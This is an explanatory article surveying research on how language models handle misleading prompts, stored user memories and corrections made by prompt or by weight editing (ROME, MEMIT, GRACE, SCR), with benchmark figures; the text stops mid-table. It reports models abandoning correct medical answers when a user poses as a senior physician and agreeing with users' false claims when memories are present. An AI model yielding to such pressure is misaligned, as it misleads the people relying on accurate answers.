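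Claimed expertise mattered more in EchoBench, a test with medical images. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* reports that posing as a senior physician was the most effective way for a user to mislead the models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave up a correct answer in 46% of the misleading trials and GPT-4.1 in 59%. Seo and colleagues suggest that authority mattered more in earlier studies partly because some of those studies' questions were open to dispute. Questions about medical images may be open to dispute too.

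### Trusting the prompt or trusting memory

A model that always follows its prompt will repeat any false dose in a patient's notes, but if it always answers from memory, it cannot use a new guideline and there is no point in supplying one. Tests that contain only false text favor a model that always answers from memory, since it can get a perfect score by ignoring the text. Wu and colleagues therefore included documents that corrected the model's mistakes as well as documents that contradicted its right answers.

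Their results show that a model can resist false text without becoming harder to correct. Claude Opus adopted false values about half as often as GPT-4o but accepted correct values just as often. Size also seems to help, since larger models in the experiment by Seo and colleagues followed wrong suggestions less often and, in most model families, accepted more of the correct ones.

A system can also use the model's confidence to choose between the two answers. Wu and colleagues had the model answer with and without the document, then compared the average token probabilities. Because these probabilities have very different distributions in the two conditions, they converted each one to a percentile among the answers from the same condition:

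final answer = the answer without the document, if its percentile is higher; otherwise, the answer with the document

If GPT-4o's own answer ranks at the 80th percentile and its answer with the document ranks at the 60th, the system keeps GPT-4o's own answer. Across both kinds of conflict, this method raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. The model wrongly followed the document in 10.7% of cases instead of 30.4%, but wrongly kept its own answer in 8.5% instead of 2.1%. The method makes the model somewhat harder to correct with a document, and it works only when the developer can see token probabilities.

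Adding more documents similarly reduces models' acceptance of correct values as well as false ones. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents, GPT-4o's adoption of false values fell from 58.2% to 38.3%, and its acceptance of correct ones fell from 90.3% to 86.8%. Claude Opus's adoption of false values fell less, from 28.7% to 23.7%, while its acceptance of correct ones fell more, from 90.1% to 77.8%.

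The model can report what the text states and point out that the claim looks wrong, which leaves the decision to the user, but getting models to do this is difficult. Mo and colleagues had a second model flag dangerous or implausible evidence in the prompt, and separately tried showing the model the answer it had given from memory. Both methods made two small models slightly more uncertain, but the models still tended to accept the evidence. Mo and colleagues concluded that the solution probably requires changes to training. Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* offers some support for this. It reports that models went along with illogical medical requests despite having the knowledge to challenge them, and that further training improved their responses.

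## Remembered facts about the user in unrelated conversations

Chat assistants with memory save details about the user from earlier conversations and insert some of them into later prompts, even if nobody mentions them again. These details are often true and useful, but each is irrelevant to most of the user's questions.

### From an old conversation to a new prompt

ChatGPT can draw on past chats, custom instructions, files, connected apps such as Gmail, and "saved memories", which are details the user asked it to keep or it kept on its own, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. As the user chats, Anthropic's Claude saves topics such as the user's job, projects and the people in their life. By default it leaves out health, religion, politics and other sensitive subjects, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

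The assistant then selects what to use. OpenAI states that ChatGPT selects information by relevance and does not search the user's history for every response. Google's Gemini can search a user's emails, photos and past chats, then condense what it finds to fit its input limit, a step that *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) calls "context packing". An older version of Claude's memory, still available on Enterprise plans, is less selective because it supplies a summary of the user's chats to every new conversation outside a project.

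The help pages do not say where in the prompt the selected text goes, so researchers rely on system prompts that people have extracted from the assistants. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, put the memories in the system prompt as a list. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, write the layout as:

input = system prompt + memories + user's question

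A memory is a short sentence such as "User has diabetes". The model reads it before the question, next to the developer's instructions.

### Why a model uses a memory it does not need

Many memory systems rank the stored facts by their similarity to the question and put the top few in the prompt, even if none is a good match. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, allowed up to five memories per question and found that the systems returned a substantial number even for completely unrelated questions. The retrieved memories look like text chosen for the question, and in most prompts such text is relevant. Instructions can also encourage the model to use the memories. The prompt in this experiment told the model to act as the user's friend and make the reply "personalized and engaging", although it asked for memories only "when relevant".

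Hu and colleagues also measured attention in Qwen3-8B and found that the model gave the memories more than twice as much attention per token as the question. That fits the explanation, but attention alone does not show what determined the answer. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) points to contextual entrainment, the tendency of models to assign higher probability to words already in the prompt. When a user asked for a gift for a cat, words from an irrelevant preference, such as "reunion" and "lively", became more likely, and the suggestions shifted toward a party.

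Google acknowledges the problem in Gemini and calls it "tunnel vision". In Venkatachary's examples, Gemini may plan a trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes them, or assume that someone with a marathon coming up wants only running socks.

### A cooking hobby and a question about HTTPS

Using an unneeded memory can make an answer irritating without making it false. Hu and colleagues define over-personalization as any of three faults: bringing up personal facts that the question does not call for, agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy, and giving nearly the same answer to different questions. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, study changes in factual answers, which they call personalization-induced hallucinations. By their definition, one occurs when:

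the most likely answer with the user's history is wrong, and the most likely answer without it is right

This is a context-induced error in which the added text is about the user.

One case in *OP-Bench* pairs a user who often talks about cooking, food blogs and kitchen tools with the question "What are the key differences between HTTP and HTTPS?" The answers below are invented, and the scores are those the two studies' graders should give them. The relevance grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, with 1 for no needless personal references. The fact grader checks only whether the response contains the correct answer.

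| Memory in prompt | Answer | Relevance | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | "HTTPS encrypts the data between your browser and the site. HTTP does not." | Near 1 | Correct |
| Yes | "Since you love cooking, picture HTTPS as a pot with a lid. It encrypts the data between your browser and the site, and HTTP does not." | Near 0 | Correct |
| Yes | "HTTPS is a faster kind of HTTP that food blogs use for recipe photos." | Near 0 | Wrong |

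Only the last answer is a personalization-induced hallucination. A memory could also introduce a factual error into an answer that never mentions food, and only the fact grader would catch it.

### How often assistants bring up unneeded facts

Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 200 questions where the memories came from another area of the user's life and were irrelevant. A second model graded how much the memories influenced each answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as a failure. Another 100 questions required a memory, and a model failed one of these if it missed any relevant fact. The table shows six of the models.

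| Model | Misused an irrelevant memory | Missed a needed memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 86% | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 91% | 12% |

GPT-4o had a low rate of misuse, but this is less impressive because it often failed to use memories at all. Claude Opus 4.5 shows that a model can use memories when it needs them and mostly ignore them otherwise.

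The median misuse rate of 53% doesn't measure how often assistants misuse memories in everyday conversations, because the researchers used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. They also gave each model three tries per question and counted the question as a failure if any answer was bad. If the tries were independent, a 53% failure rate would mean that 22% of individual answers were bad. Tries at the same question tend to turn out alike, so the true rate per answer is probably between 22% and 53%. Swapping memories at random between questions cut the failure rates by a factor of 2 to 12, so the failures do depend on what the memories contain.

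Similar caution applies to the results in *OP-Bench*. On questions unrelated to the user's interests, GPT-4o-mini's relevance score fell from 99.9 out of 100 without memory to 77.6 with a simple search of past conversations and 38.0 with MemU, a more elaborate memory system. The score without memory was bound to be near 100, because a model that has no information about the user can hardly fail this test. Hu and colleagues also kept only questions for which human reviewers judged the answer with memory inappropriate compared with the answer without it.

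### When a memory changes a factual answer

Sun and colleagues tested factual answers by combining long chat histories from 500 simulated users with trivia questions that require two or more facts. For each user, they looked for questions that resembled the user's past conversations but could not be answered from them. They gave three open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the history in four forms, such as retrieved passages or a written profile. The models answered only 9% to 40% of the questions correctly.

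There is no matching score without the history, so these figures include errors on questions the models could not have answered anyway, as well as new errors. The prompts also told the models to answer from the chat history or its summary, which did not contain the answer, so some failures may come from following that instruction. But accuracy fell as the researchers added more of the history, which suggests that the history itself caused some of the errors.

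Their repair uses a small classifier to estimate, from the model's internal state, whether the history is distorting the answer. If the risk is high, the program replaces the state at one late layer with the state computed without the history. With retrieved passages, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on trivia from 8.8% to 80.8%, so the model could evidently answer most of the questions when the history did not interfere. It also lowered accuracy on questions about the user from 35.6% to 25.6%. A version that made smaller adjustments in low-risk cases reached 80.4% on trivia and lost less than a percentage point on questions about the user. However, the two types of question are easy to tell apart, so the classifier may have learned to recognize the type of question instead of the distortion.

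Sun and colleagues also had small models play students and larger ones play teachers. The accuracy of students' final answers fell by an average of 10.5% when the teacher had a user's history. But that teacher was also told to answer concisely from the history, while the ordinary teacher was told to explain in detail, step by step, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the history itself.

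*OP-Bench* compares models with and without memory on questions that contain a false claim. In one example, a user who works for an electric vehicle company claims that electric cars never cause any emissions and asks whether everyone should switch to them at once. GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting such claims was 81.0 without memory and between 37.8 and 44.4 with it, depending on the memory system. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 88.6 to between 55.8 and 62.0. The false claim was in the question in both conditions, so it cannot explain the difference by itself. Memory seems to have made the models more likely to agree, and the instruction to act as a friend may have contributed.

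### What memory adds

Some requests are impossible to answer well without memory. A vegetarian who asks for recipes wants vegetarian ones, and Gemini needs the booking details to recommend restaurants near a user's hotel. Claude Opus 4.5 used every relevant fact on 98 of the 100 questions that required memories. When Pulipaka and colleagues filtered the memories so strictly that few remained, the average failure rate across the models in that test rose from 20% to 97%. Because these questions were written to need memories, the result shows how much memory helps on such requests but doesn't measure how common they are.

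A better memory system can make a model both more helpful and more intrusive. On LoCoMo, a test of recall across long conversations, GPT-4o-mini scored 48.7% with a simple search and 77.9% with MemOS, which organizes memories more elaborately. Its average score on *OP-Bench*, where higher is better, fell from 56.0 with the simple search to 41.9 with MemOS. But a system with poor recall can also be intrusive. Mem0 scored only 6.1% on LoCoMo and still did worse than the simple search on *OP-Bench*, at 46.3.

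### Filtering by relevance

An obvious remedy is to leave irrelevant memories out of the prompt. A program can turn the question and each memory into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measure how closely the lists point in the same direction. It includes a memory only if:

similarity(memory, question) ≥ threshold

The table shows what this and two other remedies did to average failure rates.

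| Remedy | Misused an irrelevant memory | Missed a needed memory |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity threshold of 0.6 (Pulipaka and colleagues) | 50% → 0% | 20% → 97% |
| Similarity threshold of 0.5 (Hannoon and colleagues) | 56.2% → 24.4% | 23.3% → 71.3% |
| Second model selects memories (Pulipaka and colleagues) | 50% → 31% | 19% → 27% |
| Memories grouped by area of life (Hannoon and colleagues) | 8.8 points lower | 23.3% → 20.7% |

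The thresholds work badly because similarity is a poor guide to usefulness. A question about what snacks to pack may not closely resemble a stored note about a nut allergy, while a request for sleep sounds resembles a stored taste for music with a strong rhythm. A second model can make some of these distinctions, and filtering with one caused models to miss far fewer of the memories they needed than the thresholds did. Grouping the memories under headings such as "Health" and "Schedule" keeps all of them in the prompt. It was the only one of these remedies that did not make models miss more of the memories they needed, but it also prevented the fewest failures.

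When a memory recorded a user's belief, most models deferred to it on questions that called for a neutral answer, with a median failure rate of 98% in *PersistBench*. None of the milder remedies reduced this much, including grouping memories and having a second model select the relevant ones. Selection probably failed because the belief is on the same topic as the question, so a relevance filter would keep it.

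### Asking the model to judge relevance first

Another approach is to have the model filter out irrelevant memories before it answers. In one version tested by Hu and colleagues, the model received worked examples, reasoned about each memory's relevance and kept only the useful ones. This raised GPT-4o-mini's relevance score on unrelated questions from 48.2 to 88.7 with Mem0, but lowered it from 77.6 to 74.6 with the simple search. The methods with the largest gains on *OP-Bench* often reduced recall on LoCoMo, by up to 8.5 points.

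A plain reminder is less dependable. Feng and colleagues told models to judge whether a preference applied, then asked them to classify it as one to ignore, one to use alongside general suggestions, or one to build the answer around. When the right choice was to ignore it, people chose correctly 86% of the time, compared with 38% for DeepSeek-V3, 28% for GPT-4.1, 12% for GPT-5 and 6% for Qwen2.5-7B. On problem cases from a commercial assistant, the reminder reduced the share in which the model handled every preference correctly from 48.2% to 12.6%.

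Feng and colleagues got better results by having the model reason about why the user chose those words. For each possible use of a memory, the model generates the question that a user with that aim would have asked and compares it with the real one. For example, a user who wanted loud music would be unlikely to ask for help falling asleep. The model also ranks the aims by how plausible the memories make them, then picks the aim with the best combined rank. This method handled every preference correctly in 73.4% of the commercial cases. The researchers describe it as resolving about 80% of them, but the ordinary prompt already handled nearly half. On their own, harder test, the share rose from 1.3% to only 24.0%.

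People also differ on which uses of memory are appropriate, so *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collects users' own judgments of answers that use memories in different ways and tries to learn from them. Existing products rely partly on users to control how memories are used. In ChatGPT, a user can select "Don't mention this again", mark a source as not relevant, or start a temporary chat without memories. These controls work best when the user notices an unwanted memory in a response. But OpenAI warns that the sources listed under a response may not include everything that shaped it, so a user may be unable to tell that a memory has changed a factual answer.

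## Correcting known hallucinations by prompt and by weight editing

A developer who knows that a model gives a particular wrong answer can supply the right one in the prompt, which is called in-context editing, or edit the weights so that the model produces it. Either correction can make other answers worse, and several studies have measured this effect for both methods.

### The errors that weight editing targets

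Researchers write an edit as e = (s, r, o, o′). Here s is the subject, r the relation, o the object that the model currently gives and o′ the object it should give. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, use the question of who OpenAI's chief scientist is. A model with old training data answers Ilya Sutskever, so the edit is:

e = (OpenAI, chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, Jakub Pachocki)

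The old object is an error stored in the weights, so an editor has nothing to replace when the context causes the error. For example, a model that places Greece in Asia only after reading about Japan already has the right continent in its weights. The notation also doesn't fit an invented answer about something nonexistent, such as the Storyhouse bookstore, because there is no true o′ to write. Huang and colleagues call any factually wrong answer a hallucination, including an outdated one.

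### How the editors work

Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). To find where a model recalls a fact, they ran GPT-2 XL three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the tokens of the subject's name, which made "Seattle" less likely. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal state, at one layer and one token, to its value from the first run. If "Seattle" became likely again, that state mattered for recalling the fact.

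Averaged across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring the output of a feed-forward network recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the output of attention recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name.

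ROME therefore changes one weight matrix, W, in one of these networks. It treats the matrix as a lookup table that receives a key (a list of numbers representing the subject) and returns a value (a list that carries facts about it). The new matrix is:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The key k is averaged over short random texts that end with the subject's name. ROME uses gradient descent to find a value v that makes the model answer o′, with a penalty for changing how the model continues a phrase such as "OpenAI is a". The matrix currently returns Wk, so the edit must add v − Wk to its output for k. C summarizes the keys that the layer receives on a sample of Wikipedia text, and multiplying by its inverse shifts the change away from directions that are common in ordinary keys. The added part is a rank-one matrix, meaning one column of numbers times one row.

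With this formula, W′ returns exactly v for the key k. For any other key q, the output changes by Λ × (C⁻¹k)ᵀq, so the side effect depends on how much q overlaps with k. Suppose that C has no effect, keys have two numbers and values have one. If k is (1, 0) and the edit has to raise its output from 2 to 5, then Λ is 3. The output for the key (0, 1) doesn't change, but the output for (0.8, 0.6) rises by 2.4. A question about OpenAI's chief executive has the same subject as the edit, so its key should be close to k and most of the change applies to it too. Whether the answer stays the same then depends mainly on how well v preserves the other facts about OpenAI.

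MEMIT extends ROME to several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. Fine-tuning continues training the model on the new answer. FT-L trains one layer while limiting the size of the change, FT-M trains the same layer on only the words of the answer, and LoRA trains small additional matrices while the original ones stay fixed. GRACE also keeps the original weights fixed. It stores the internal state that a corrected question produces, along with a replacement state that leads to the right answer. When a later question produces a state close enough to the stored one, GRACE substitutes the replacement.

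### Testing editors on verified errors

Huang and colleagues built HalluEditBench (ICLR 2025) because the usual tests did not check that a model was wrong before the edit. On three of those tests, Llama2-7B already scored 47%, 37% and 61% before editing. Editing it with ROME or MEMIT raised the scores to about 95% to 97%, and editing it with FT-M raised them to almost exactly 100%.

The high starting scores cannot be the whole problem. A model that scores 100% after editing has corrected every answer it first got wrong, yet FT-M corrected only about 60% of verified errors in two of the three models that Huang and colleagues tested. The scoring method is probably another cause. He, Song and Sun (2025) point out in *Knowledge Updating?* that many studies use "teacher forcing", which shows the model the correct earlier tokens of an answer while testing it on the next one. The model can then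 get credit for an answer it would never have written unaided. When He and colleagues made Llama-2-7B write whole answers, it scored 1.85% on ZsRE before editing, compared with the 37% that Huang and colleagues had measured on that dataset.

To collect real errors, Huang and colleagues took 143,557 facts from Wikidata, a public database, covering 26 topics from countries to brands. They discarded questions with more than one answer in the database, such as which country has diplomatic relations with Canada. They then asked Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-v0.3-7B the rest and kept the questions each model got wrong, between 12,619 and 14,366 per model. The benchmark uses about 2,000 of these for each model.

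In one error, Llama3-8B named "Pierreport Hill" as the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago. The table shows how the five measures apply to this error.

| Measure | Example question | Counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | What is the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago? | El Cerro del Aripo |
| Generalization | Which country has El Cerro del Aripo as its highest point? | Trinidad and Tobago |
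| Portability | Which mountain range is the highest point in? | Northern Range |
| Locality | What is the capital city of Trinidad and Tobago? | Same answer as before the edit |
| Robustness | The user objects, then asks if El Cerro del Aripo is the highest point | Yes |

Generalization also includes rewordings, yes-or-no questions and multiple choice. Portability questions take up to six steps.

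The seven methods were ROME, MEMIT, FT-L, FT-M, LoRA, GRACE and a simple form of in-context editing that puts the new fact in the prompt. In-context editing corrected more errors than any of the five weight-changing methods, and only GRACE did better. In-context editing was also the only method that clearly improved answers to the generalization questions. GRACE made those answers worse than before editing, so its success in correcting errors seems to depend on matching the exact question. In a test on Llama-2 by He and colleagues, GRACE showed the same weakness, giving the new answer to 91.9% of the edited questions but to only 0.4% of rewordings.

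The models already answered some of the generalization questions correctly before editing. So whether a stored error appears depends partly on how the question is worded, and a model can contain the right answer and still fail the one question researchers used to detect the error.

### What a locality score of 60% means

With the new fact in the prompt, Llama3-8B kept only about 60% of its answers to other questions about the same subject. The figure was close to 80% for places and about 50% for art. Most of the alternatives did worse. FT-M also did well, with about 80% on Mistral, but the other five methods kept fewer than 40% on both models.

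Locality is hard to interpret because it counts any change of answer against the method, including a change from wrong to right. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly before the edit, and 40 answers then change. If all 40 were right and are now wrong, accuracy falls to 30%. If the changes correct all 30 wrong answers and spoil 10 right ones, accuracy rises to 90%. Locality is 60% in both cases. Huang and colleagues report no breakdown, and their example locality questions come without reference answers, so in-context editing could have lowered accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to 40 percentage points.

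They also report no control that asks the same questions with an unrelated sentence of the same length in place of the new fact. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang found that even meaningless pseudo-words change models' answers, so some of the 40% may come from having extra text in the prompt, though users would see the changed answers either way. If 75% of answers stayed the same with the unrelated sentence, the content of the fact would account for only about 15 of the 40 points.

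Results for the same method can also differ greatly between studies. In HalluEditBench, GRACE had the lowest locality of seven methods on Llama2-7B, while He and colleagues measured 98% to 100% for GRACE on a version of the same model. He and colleagues counted how many correct answers stayed correct, while HalluEditBench counted how many answers of any kind stayed the same. The two studies may also have used different settings for how close a match GRACE requires.

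### Edited facts under challenge

To measure robustness, Huang and colleagues told the model up to ten times that its answer was wrong and each time asked whether the corrected fact was true. In-context editing and GRACE did poorly. On Llama2-7B, every method's score fell sharply, but on the other two models the scores for ROME and MEMIT barely changed. However, the correct reply was always "Yes", so a model that agreed with everything would have scored perfectly.

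*On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (Ma, Ju and colleagues, 2024) tested the same weakness with free-form answers. It compared weight editors with IKE, a version of in-context editing that includes worked examples alongside the new fact. The table shows the share of Llama-2-7B's answers that contained the new object.

| Question | ROME | MEMIT | IKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
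| As a fill-in-the-blank sentence | 66.7% | 73.4% | 97.8% |
| After a Wikipedia text about the subject | 55.7% | 81.2% | 93.2% |
| After that text, with a pronoun for the subject | 21.3% | 39.6% | 83.5% |
| When the user raises doubts | 16.9% | 24.2% | 1.3% |

In-context editing was the most reliable method under every change of wording and the least reliable when the user expressed doubt. A plausible reason is that the new fact is only text in the prompt, so a user's objection is later text that competes with it. Whether abandoning the edit is a fault depends on whether the edit is true. The edits in this table replace true facts with false ones, and one of the two kinds of doubt suggests the original answer, so a model that abandons the edit may be returning to the truth. In HalluEditBench the edits are true, so abandoning them can bring back the error.

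In another experiment, Ma and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 50 false facts into Llama-2-7B-chat, one at a time. GPT-4 played a user who talked with the edited model about topics related to each fact without stating the new answer. One false fact was that Richard Dawkins wrote *Misery*, and the user brought up his work as a biologist. Human annotators then read the transcripts.

In 38% of the conversations, the model first gave the new answer and later went back to the old one. In another 22%, it rejected the new answer without returning to the old one. The annotators found obvious hallucinations in 78%, such as a claim that China borders the United Kingdom across the Pacific Ocean. In 16%, the model said that a real person or thing was fictional.

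With 50 conversations, the true rate behind the 38% could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 52%. The main results also include no conversations with the unedited model, which might have made many of the same false statements. The reversions are better evidence against the editor, since they show that the old answer was still in the model and that ordinary conversation could bring it out. But the inserted facts were false and conflicted with much of what the model had learned, so true corrections might last longer.

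Benchmarks for model editing may also understate its difficulty because they use obscure facts. Ma and colleagues found that ROME and MEMIT worked less well on reworded questions when the subject's Wikipedia page had many visitors. For the most visited subjects, ROME's success was about 14 points below its average.

### Replacing edits with selected text

He and colleagues argue that developers should stop editing weights for small updates. Each edit can overwrite part of an earlier one, and nobody knows for certain that a model stores a fact in one place. Their alternative, selective contextual reasoning (SCR), keeps the new facts as sentences in a separate store. A search program finds the sentences closest in meaning to a question, and the model picks the relevant one or replies that none is relevant. The prompt then contains the question and the chosen fact, or only the question if the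 model chose none.

The second step matters because a similarity search cannot reliably distinguish two facts about the same subject. For example, one test edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria. A question about DiCaprio's mother closely resembles that edit but is unrelated to it.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B after all 839 edits from one of the two datasets were applied one after another. AlphaEdit is a more recent weight editor that restricts its changes to directions that existing knowledge does not use.

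| Method | Edited question | Reworded question | Unrelated answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 58.5% | 42.4% | 16.9% |
| GRACE | 95.4% | 0.1% | 98.4% |
| SCR | 92.4% | 83.6% | 98.0% |

SCR kept 98% of the unrelated answers because it usually left the new fact out of the prompt. When the model selects no stored fact as relevant, its final prompt is the same as if no edit existed. HalluEditBench used different questions and scoring, so its 60% is not directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that much of the harm from in-context editing comes from adding facts to prompts that don't need them.

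The comparison puts some of the editors at a disadvantage. ROME was not designed for hundreds of edits in a row, and on Llama-2 its average score over all measures was about 45% after ten edits and zero after 100. AlphaEdit scored zero on Llama-2, which He and colleagues attribute to settings tuned for Llama-3. SCR also did worse on Llama-2, where it gave the new answer to only 52% of the edited questions. It also slows down every answer, since the system first has to search the store and have the model judge relevance, whereas an edit to the weights adds no delay.

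### The argument from fragile representations

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, offer a reason to expect weight edits to cause damage far from their target. He, Song and Sun are among the co-authors, so this is not an independent test of their proposal. The argument concerns the hidden representation at a layer, a list of thousands of numbers that varies from input to input. Some combinations of these numbers, called directions, vary a lot and others hardly at all. For each direction, Ren and colleagues compare the change an edit causes with the direction's normal strength:

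R = √n × |c| / σ

Here c is the change along the direction, n is the number of sample inputs, and σ (the singular value) measures how much the representation varies along that direction across the samples. The normal strength is σ/√n. A change of 0.01 is 1% of the normal strength in a direction where that strength is 1, but ten times the normal strength where it is 0.001. At layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the largest singular value was 40 million times the smallest, so even a tiny edit can overwhelm the signal in the weakest directions. If successive edits push the same way, R grows in proportion to their number.

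This argument does not show that distorting a direction leads to wrong answers. Ren and colleagues do not assume that the weak directions carry any meaning, and if they carry none, distorting them may do no harm. As evidence of harm, they report that the distortion correlated with worse performance as edits accumulated. For ROME, the correlations ranged from −0.86 to −0.91 across the four measures, but for AlphaEdit, none of the four was statistically significant. Even ROME's correlations do not show that distortion causes the damage, because both can increase with the number of edits.

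The experiments give clearer evidence, though not all of it supports the paper's claim that weight editing consistently damages core abilities. After 100 edits to a reasoning model, ROME had reduced its accuracy on mathematics problems to almost zero, while AlphaEdit barely reduced it and in some cases raised it. An edited model might also start with the new answer and then reason its way back to the old one. With SCR, the same model gave the new answer to 90% of the edited questions, compared with 46% with AlphaEdit.

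Locality scores again need careful interpretation. AlphaEdit scored 8.4% on Llama-3.1-8B with ZsRE in this paper, but 76.4% in the earlier one by He and colleagues. The 2026 scores appear to measure accuracy, since the unedited reasoning model scored only 15.5%. If so, AlphaEdit's 8.0% on that model means that it lost about half its correct answers, rather than 92% of them. Ren and colleagues call their theory a falsifiable hypothesis and say their results are not a wholesale rejection of weight editing.

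### The reply from newer editors

The best reply is that models collapse because of how older editors combine successive edits, and that better methods avoid it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, start from the observation that MEMIT can apply 10,000 edits together in one batch but ruins the model if it applies them one at a time. A batch edit looks for the change Δ to the original weights W₀ that minimizes:

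λ₁ × ‖(W₀ + Δ)K − V‖² + λ₂ × ‖(W₀ + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

K and V are the keys and values of all the new facts, and K₀ and V₀ are those of the knowledge to preserve. The first term is the error on the new facts, the second is the disturbance to old ones, and λ₁ and λ₂ set their relative importance. Older editors that apply facts one at a time compute each change without accounting for earlier edits, and the changes accumulate. Liu and colleagues keep a running summary of all the keys so far and use it to update the weights, so that after each edit the weights match those from editing all the facts so far in a single batch.

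They prove that the size of the weights can grow in proportion to the number of edits with the older approach, but stays below a fixed limit with theirs. This matters for the argument of Ren and colleagues, because distortion cannot keep building up if the total change to the weights is bounded. The limit doesn't rule out amplification of the first few edits. The exact match with a batch holds only if the method edits one layer, or several layers independently.

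After 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B with this method, the model gave the new answer to 91.3% of the edited questions in CounterFact, a set of false facts. Its accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU was 70.5%, compared with 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits. Other recent methods allow even more edits. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reports that models edited with older methods, including AlphaEdit, lost nearly all general ability within about 4,000 edits, while its own method avoided collapse over 20,877. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) attributes fine-tuning's poor record to training on each fact to completion before starting the next. With a more standard training schedule, fine-tuning reached 100,000 edits without loss of general ability.

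These results counter the claim that weight editing inevitably ruins a model, but they are much weaker evidence that it leaves other facts alone. In the Qwen3-8B experiment, only 49.0% of reworded questions got the new answer, and locality was 8.8%. Locality was already only 11.3% after 1,000 edits, so most of any damage came early. The results table gives no score for the unedited model, whose locality may also have been low if the measure is accuracy, as it seems to be in the work of Ren and colleagues. On ZsRE the scores were better, at 84.5% for reworded questions and 37.2% for locality.

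Tests that use false facts also measure how well an editor can overwrite an answer, which is not quite the same as correcting a model's own mistakes. *CrispEdit* (2026), another editor designed to preserve general abilities, leaves the removal of hallucinations to future work. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, using software package names that models had invented. These names are a security risk because an attacker can publish a malicious package under one of them.

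Package recommendations have no single right answer to substitute, so the method trains small added matrices to make invented package names less likely and real ones more likely. Across three models, it reduced the rate of invented packages by 79.9% on the prompts used for editing and by 65.4% on new ones. The reduction was only 12.8% when the models wrote code instead of recommending packages. Several competing methods also lowered the rate of invented names, but did so by making the models name fewer packages of any kind.

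## A stated fact that spreads to questions about other subjects

A new fact can change a model's answers about unrelated subjects. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, used the weight editor ROME to make GPT-2-medium place the Louvre in Rome. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre, the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome", and it gave higher logits to words related to Rome, such as "Vatican". The researchers call this the "loud facts" problem. A statement in the prompt can have a similar effect on an unedited model, so a fair test has to separate the effect of the edit from the effect of the prompt.

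### How CounterFact+ measures the spread

CounterFact, the older test, contains 21,919 false statements for model-editing methods to insert. One changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. To check for side effects, CounterFact includes prompts about other subjects that share the original answer, such as "The native language of Montesquieu is", which should still be completed with "French". These prompts never mention Darrieux, so they are unlikely to reveal an edit that affects answers about other people when she is mentioned. CounterFact+ therefore adds the edited fact before each prompt, in this case "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English."

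The main measure is:

neighborhood score = share of neighbor questions for which P(original answer) > P(new answer)

For Montesquieu, the model passes if "French" is more likely than "English", even if some third word is more likely than both. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues added a measure that covers the whole vocabulary, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum over all tokens w of P(w) × log(P(w) / P\*(w))

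P is the unedited model's probability for a token and P\* is the edited model's. The sum is zero if the two models agree exactly. Suppose the unedited model gives "French" 80% and "English" 20%, and the edited model gives them 60% and 40%. The neighborhood score doesn't change, because "French" is still more likely, but the divergence is 0.09.

Adding the statement to the prompt multiplied the divergence for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, by about 5 after a ROME edit and by about 11 after a MEMIT edit. The published values are too small to be the sum in the formula. The value for ROME, for example, is 0.000018, but the shift in the two answers' probabilities alone implies nearly 0.03. The values appear to be averages over the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, so only their ratios are informative.

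### The statement and the edit, separately and together

Two later papers, *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) and *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024), report the same kind of test on GPT-J. The table gives the neighborhood score in percent, first without the statement in the prompt and then with it.

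| GPT-J | Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
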